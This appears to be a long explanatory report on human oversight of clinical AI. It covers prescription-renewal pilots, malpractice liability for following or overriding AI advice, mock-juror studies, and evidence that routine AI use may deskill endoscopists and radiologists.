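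A licence can limit an AI to tasks at which it has proved itself, and a regulator can withdraw the licence. But licensing for doctors assumes that someone who passes an examination will remain roughly the same doctor afterwards. An AI's developer can replace the model overnight, so a licence would have to specify which changes require a new test. One faulty update could also harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, whereas one bad doctor sees a few dozen a day.

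Requiring a clinician's approval also has drawbacks, particularly for routine work. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 903, partly because it would have required licensed professionals to approve even routine screening results in mental health care. A therapist who has to sign off hundreds of ordinary questionnaires may soon sign without reading them, and those approvals would then count legally as human decisions despite involving hardly any human judgment.

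Utah has gone furthest in testing the alternative. In January 2026 the state announced a trial, for which it waived some of its usual rules, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The AI asks the patient questions, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may act without that check.

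Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug, and a patient who waits too long may run out of medicine. The AMA's John Whyte warned that AI without physician input could seriously endanger patients.

The initial check can catch common faults but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which could be far too high for a drug that needs regular blood tests. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, doctors would have to check about 3,000 renewals without finding an error. Continued sampling after the AI starts to act alone is therefore more informative than the first 250 cases, provided the reviewers also find out what happened to the patients.

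From January, AB 1979 would appear to make the same arrangement illegal in California, where AI may not perform a licensed professional's functions independently. In Utah, a pharmacist still has to dispense the drug and can refuse. The pharmacist may be the only clinician who can still override the AI, and has usually not examined the patient.

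## How does the risk of being blamed affect the choice to override?

A law against retaliation would protect a clinician from her employer, but an injured patient could still sue her for negligence. In the United States, the patient generally has to show that the clinician fell short of the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The lawyers Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), describe that standard as roughly the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would provide with the resources available. A bad outcome does not prove negligence, because competent physicians also make mistakes.

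US courts have traditionally judged malpractice claims by what physicians customarily do, which expert witnesses explain to the jury. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, moved towards a standard of "reasonable medical care", which sometimes allows a jury to find that a customary practice is out of date. But *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) notes that states may adopt the change slowly or in part, and that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

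### Who is exposed in each case

The same three lawyers first analysed the problem in a short paper for *JAMA*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined an AI that advises on the dose of a chemotherapy drug and sometimes recommends a nonstandard one. They concluded that a physician would face liability only if she departed from standard care and the patient came to harm. Applied to the four possible results of following or overriding an AI, their analysis gives this picture:

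| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician follows** | No injury, so no claim | Wrong acceptance: she is exposed if the AI recommended nonstandard care, but usually has a defence if it recommended standard care |
| **Clinician overrides** | Wrong override: she is exposed if she gave nonstandard care, but usually has a defence if she gave standard care | No injury, so no claim |

On this view, liability depends on the treatment given, whatever the AI advised. Suppose the AI correctly recommends a high dose, but the physician gives the standard one and the cancer spreads. She would probably not be liable, although her patient would have done better if she had followed the advice. The 2019 paper therefore concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool", a passage Ridley quotes in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. This gives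 physicians a reason to reject unusual advice even when it is good.

According to HealthExec, Price and his co-authors predicted that physicians would be able to cite AI advice in defence of nonstandard care well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it. Liability would come later, their 2024 chapter explains, because courts often excuse physicians who follow a practice that a respectable minority of their colleagues still accept. This protects physicians who stick to older methods. As of 2024, no court had directly decided how an AI output affects the standard of care. By May 2026, Gerke thought the standard might already be changing faster than most physicians realise, Physicians Practice (2026) reported.

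In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that under English law a doctor could be negligent either for overriding an AI or for following it. In her view, doctors have no general duty to follow an AI merely because it is more accurate on average. A duty could arise if the tool is lawful to use, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can make clinical sense of its output. A doctor who overrides such a tool should have a reason based on the patient or on the tool's known limits. But blindly accepting an output that contradicts the other evidence may also be negligent.

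The distinction between standard and nonstandard care is hard to apply to missed diagnoses, because a court has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality. An AI's mark on the scan suggests that the abnormality was visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a miss once somebody has pointed it out to them. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could show the jury where the AI found the abnormality.

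The hospital may also have to pay damages. It is generally liable for the negligence of nurses and other employees, and sometimes for that of independent physicians whom it presents as its own. A patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing the AI. Palmieri and colleagues note that a physician could cite the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance to argue that the organisation is responsible. Developers have been harder to sue, because most courts have treated such software as advice to a physician who makes the decision. The clinician's freedom to override the tool therefore helps protect its developer from liability.

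### How mock jurors judge a missed brain bleed

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have studied mock jurors instead. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues ran two experiments with the same invented case. In it, a radiologist checks the CT scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and misses a bleed in the brain. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes irreversible injury (AJMC, 2026).

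The first experiment, published in 2025, had more than 1,300 participants and also included a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
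| The AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The verdict went against the radiologist in half of cases when the AI also missed the bleed, and in almost three-quarters when the AI had flagged it, although his mistake was the same.

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether changing how the radiologist read the scan could reduce that penalty. All 282 participants judged a case in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist missed it. In one version, he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty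 after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error puts the true difference at roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first experiment when there was no AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. However, these figures come from separate samples and slightly different questions.

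The experiment did not test why. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading looks like passive deference to the AI, but that fits this case poorly because the radiologist had just overruled the AI. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care than one.

### How people judge treatment decisions

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) turned the chemotherapy example into an experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about an AI that recommended either the standard dose or a dose five times as high, and a physician who followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made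 that decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

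| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first and third rows describe the same treatment, since a physician who rejects the high dose gives the standard one. In the 2020 study, going against the AI's advice lowered the physician's score by 1.22 points, whether the physician gave the standard dose or the high one. Departing from standard care lowered it by only 0.68 points. The participants cared more about whether the physician had agreed with the AI than about whether the dose was standard, whereas in the 2019 legal analysis only the dose mattered.

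The US results from 2023 show the same pattern, but disagreeing with the AI lowered ratings by only 0.42 points and choosing a nonstandard dose lowered them by 0.29. The researchers reworded the question, so the smaller effects may not reflect a change in attitudes. When the AI recommended the high dose, the 2023 participants judged following the recommendation and rejecting it about equally reasonable. German physicians were more lenient overall, and judged a colleague most harshly for rejecting standard advice.

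Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards calling even the least popular decisions reasonable. A difference of half a point might change few verdicts. Neither this experiment nor those on the brain bleed reproduced a real trial, in which experts for each side would explain how far the physician should have trusted the AI.

The public may blame the hospital too. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how people reacted to harm when a physician worked alone and when AI was involved in the care. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved and said they were more likely to complain or take legal action. The reaction was milder when the physician had worked interactively with the AI. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep physicians visibly involved, even if they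 catch few errors.

### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

Suppose the doctor treating the man with the lung spot finds his old scan, sees that the spot hasn't grown, and now puts the chance of cancer at 3%. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a needless biopsy, she should override the program's label. Among 100 such patients, overriding would delay treatment for three people with cancer, while following the label would give 97 people a needless biopsy. The needless biopsies would do about three times as much harm as the delays.

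Her own legal risk favors following the AI. If she overrides it, each of the three patients could sue her and use the program's mark as evidence. The other 97 would have little to complain about unless the biopsy went wrong, and even then she could reply that the AI had recommended it. Following the AI therefore protects her from three possible lawsuits, but puts 97 patients through unnecessary biopsies.

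Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain bleed experiments, describes this pressure on radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and further tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

Fear of blame puts less pressure on clinicians to agree with the AI when it gives an all-clear. A radiologist who reports something the AI did not mark mainly risks ordering a needless test, so she has little reason to keep quiet. Fear of blame should therefore encourage clinicians to accept the AI's false alarms more than its missed diagnoses. When the AI recommends an unusual treatment, the traditional legal standard favours rejecting the advice.

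### Does fear of blame change what clinicians do?

Many clinicians are afraid of being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, health professionals wanted to know how liable they would be for an AI's mistakes, and some worried that patients would use AI against them.

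But that fear does not stop them from overriding. Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts, even though the software logs every one. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked disagreed with the AI's blood clot flags far more often than with its all-clears. One might expect the opposite if fear of missing a clot were their main influence, though the difference could arise because flags tend to be wrong more often than all-clears. These figures show that clinicians don't always protect themselves by agreeing, but they can't show how many more false alarms clinicians would dismiss if nobody could sue them.

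### Ways to reduce the pressure

A documented double reading is the easiest remedy to adopt. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that it would take radiologists longer but would probably reduce their liability when they miss something. A department could limit the extra time by requiring the second look only when the AI disagrees with the first reading. A double reading protects radiologists only partly, since more than half of the mock jurors still found a breach. The studies of reading order also found that clinicians who commit to an answer first tend to resist correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

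Good records also help because, as Berz explains, English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it should have kept. She recommends recording both the AI output and how the clinician weighed it. For the lung spot, one line noting that it had not grown in four years would show a court that the doctor had a reason. Berz also suggests that a second physician automatically review serious disagreements.

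Lawyers could tell jurors how often the AI is wrong. In the first brain bleed experiment, this information cut the share of verdicts against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI from half to a third. For a doctor who overrode a flag, the useful figure is the share of flags that are false. In the original example, half of the lung program's marks were false, and a juror who knew that would have less reason to think the doctor was reckless. But hospitals can provide such figures only if they have measured them.

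Sharing liability with hospitals or developers sounds fair, and some companies already accept liability. Digital Diagnostics takes responsibility for injuries caused by its AI for detecting diabetic eye disease, and carries malpractice insurance for the system. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI causes harm, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

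If an AI developer pays for errors only when the clinician followed its product, she bears less of the cost of wrongly accepting an output but the same cost as before for wrongly overriding one. That would give her even more reason to agree with the AI. To avoid this, a hospital or insurer would have to cover both kinds of error on the same terms.

Hospitals might resist taking on more liability unless AI prevents enough injuries. In a hypothetical example from the 2024 chapter, there are 150 injuries a year, and physicians, the hospital and developers are each liable for 50. AI then shifts the physicians' share to the hospital. If AI also cuts injuries by 60%, the hospital is liable for 40, which is 10 fewer than before. If it cuts them by only 40%, the hospital is liable for 60, so it has a reason to reject the tool even though it would prevent 60 injuries a year.

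A safe harbour, which exempts people from liability if they meet set conditions, can have the same flaw as one-sided insurance. Protecting doctors who follow an approved AI would leave those who override it more exposed by comparison. Endorsement by NICE could have a similar but milder effect, since according to Berz, following an endorsed tool is good evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from it has to explain why. A more balanced rule would protect either decision if the clinician had examined the relevant evidence and recorded a sound clinical reason. Courts would still have to judge whether the reason was sound, because otherwise clinicians could gain protection by recording any reason at all.

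Berz also raises the possibility of no-fault compensation where it is impractical to work out who or what caused the harm. Patients would receive money without having to prove negligence, so doctors would have less to fear from disagreeing with an AI. Such a scheme would probably require legislation, and regulators or professional boards would have to deal with careless doctors because patients would no longer have a reason to sue them.

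## Does regular use of AI weaken the ability to override it?

To notice that an AI output is wrong, a clinician usually has to do at least part of the AI's task. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist has to find it herself, and if it marks a harmless scar, she has to recognise that it is harmless. Clinicians keep these skills through practice. Those who let a reliable program do the searching get less practice, and may be unable to take over when the program fails.

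Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician once had. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) distinguishes it from "never-skilling", in which trainees skip the fundamentals and never acquire the skill, and "mis-skilling", in which they learn the AI's mistakes. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), deskilling is the easiest of these problems to detect and treat, because a clinician's results fall below her earlier ones and she can resume the practice she gave up. A trainee who never learned to read a scan alone has no earlier results to compare with.

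Even a partial loss of skill can make overrides harmful. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A clinician who corrects 60% of its errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs fixes 60 errors and introduces 45. If her skill declines and she corrects only 40% of the AI's errors, she fixes 40 and still introduces 45, so her patients would do better if she never overrode it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

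The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID in late 2021. This AI system marks suspected polyps on the screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

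The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival so that the endoscopists could get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
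|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Endoscopist found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and fell at every centre. An ordinary trial would have compared only the last two columns, and AI would have appeared to improve detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI because regular use had already made the doctors in the comparison group less attentive.

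The study did not test whether endoscopists could catch the AI's errors. But finding an adenoma that the AI has failed to mark takes much the same skill as the one the study tested.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so detection might have fallen even without it. The detection rate with AI on gives some reason to suspect this. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish rate from 28% to about 34%, but the rate was only 25%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the rate could also have been low because endoscopists had stopped searching carefully.

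The patients' median age fell from 62 in the earlier group to 59 in the later group, and endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. Age alone can't explain the drop in detection, because the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection slightly. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the later group could have been at lower risk in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

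Workload is another possible explanation. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. But the study counted only diagnostic procedures, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a study from Montreal, also suggests that fatigue is not the whole explanation. Endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in 39% of their first three patients of the day and 41% of later ones. The Polish endoscopists may still have hurried, and the Polish study has no data on inspection times.

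A few endoscopists account for much of the fall. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain why the highest rates fell furthest, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall across the whole group.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of advanced adenomas per patient did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because large growths are easier to see, so a less careful search would miss mostly small ones. The study was also too small to rule out even a halving of the number of advanced adenomas per patient.

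Doctors with decades of experience were also unlikely to lose much skill within three months, as Budzyń and colleagues argue. If AI caused the fall, it more likely changed how carefully the doctors searched than whether they could recognise an adenoma. In an eye-tracking experiment that the researchers cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and that habit might carry over to days when it is off.

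### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

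| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly after AI, but the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas theirs had stopped, so any deskilling may be temporary.

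In one study, radiologists working without AI reported nodules (small spots in the lung) on fewer scans after a period of using it, but the rate recovered after three more months without it. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), three senior radiologists reread 980 chest CT scans that they had first reported before they ever used AI for such scans. They had originally reported nodules on 37.8% of the scans. After about 26 months with AI, they reread the scans without it and reported nodules on 26.5%. After three more months without AI, the figure was 43.2%.

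The radiologists wrote the original reports during clinical work but reread the scans for a study, using only the images, and this difference might explain some of the drop. The two rereadings were done under the same conditions, so the rise between them is better evidence of recovery, though the radiologists were seeing the scans for a third time. The study also had no independent check on which nodules were real, so some of the extra nodules could be false alarms.

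The drop in Wu and colleagues' study mainly involved nodules of 5 mm or less. The results of all three studies would be consistent if regular use of AI temporarily makes clinicians worse at finding small abnormalities. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size while AI was still in use. The Norwegian trial counted only larger polyps after AI use had ended, so it could have missed such an effect. No study has tested this explanation, and a change in the Polish patients would also explain the difference.

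*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, found evidence against deskilling. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half of its rooms. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others did not get worse. But three years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill. The patients in the two kinds of room also seem to have differed, and developers of the AI were among the researchers, according to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

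### Do trainees learn from AI or lean on it?

AI can point out abnormalities that trainees would have missed, but it can also spare them the effort of looking. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also appeared to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. With only three doctors in each group, the difference could reflect individual talent.

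In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI, but after statistical adjustment, none of the gain remained once they stopped using it. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

AI may teach better when trainees use it for feedback than when it does the work for them. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 radiology residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with a computer aid averaged 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. At Penda Health in Kenya, clinicians triggered fewer red alerts over time, perhaps because they learned from the AI's comments or just wrote fuller notes.

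Experiments outside medicine show that an AI tool's design affects how well people later perform without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' performance in mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A tutor designed to support their learning largely avoided this harm.

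The greatest concern is for trainees who never work without AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, warns that they may not learn to recognise when the AI is wrong. It also reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

### Scheduled work without AI

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may search less for polyps because they are focusing more on other tasks, such as deciding which growths matter. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend regular practice without AI, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of performance with and without it.

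Nobody has tested this as a safeguard in a controlled trial. The Polish endoscopists performed 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating days with and without it is not enough to prevent it. The recovery in Wu and colleagues' study suggests that a longer break might help, but the study had no comparison group that kept using AI.

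Practising without AI can also harm patients. Based on the Polish figures, endoscopists would find adenomas in about three fewer patients for every 100 they examined with the AI off. Radiologists can avoid this risk by practising on old scans. Endoscopists can use recorded video to practise recognising polyps, but they can't use it to practise steering the camera to find them.

### Forming a judgement first

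Clinicians who answer before seeing an AI output have to keep doing the task themselves. Experiments have tested how answering first affects individual decisions, but not whether it preserves skill over months or years.

*Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) describes two hospitals in Beijing where radiologists are supposed to make every diagnosis before AI checks it, but notes that some may rely on the AI's results. The study compared radiologists' reports from before and after the hospitals introduced AI. Because the radiologists had AI available for all the later reports, the study can't show whether making the diagnosis first protected their unaided skill.

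If software hid the AI's output until the clinician had answered, the hospital could also use those first answers to track how well its clinicians perform without AI. The answers could understate their ability, because people may try less hard when they know that help is coming. In a mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

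### Testing clinicians on planted errors

Researchers have often planted errors to measure automation bias, but there is no good evidence on whether regular tests with planted errors preserve skill. Britain's breast-screening programme already requires every reader to take a test called PERFORMS, which consists of 60 examinations followed by individual feedback, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*. To run such tests, the programme could add AI outputs, a few of them wrong, to some of these cases.

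Such a test would also need to include correct AI outputs, or readers could pass by rejecting everything. Even then, it would give only a rough score for each person. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the eye-tracking study of British screening readers included only 14 cancers that the AI missed. A reader who found ten of them would score 71%, but her true rate could be from about 42% to 92%. A hospital would have to combine several tests before drawing conclusions about an individual.

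Feedback on an AI's errors might help clinicians recognise them. Before the London breast-screening study, Warren and colleagues gave readers training that included 100 cases showing the AI's decision beside the correct answer. The readers still overruled many correct recalls, and the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the training helped. Feedback alone may not be enough, since physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments kept following labels that their patients' outcomes contradicted.

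### Why a right to override is not enough

A right to override protects patients only if clinicians can still recognise an error. California's AB 1979 requires health care providers to let clinicians use their own judgement, but a hospital could comply even if its clinicians had lost the skill to do so. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring hospitals to assign oversight to competent people, though it sets no test of whether they can detect the system's errors.

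Hospitals that count a clinician's review as a safety check should have to measure how many wrong outputs their clinicians catch and how many correct ones they reject. If clinicians catch too few errors, the hospital should retrain them or add another check. Until it does, it should not treat their approval as evidence that an output is safe.
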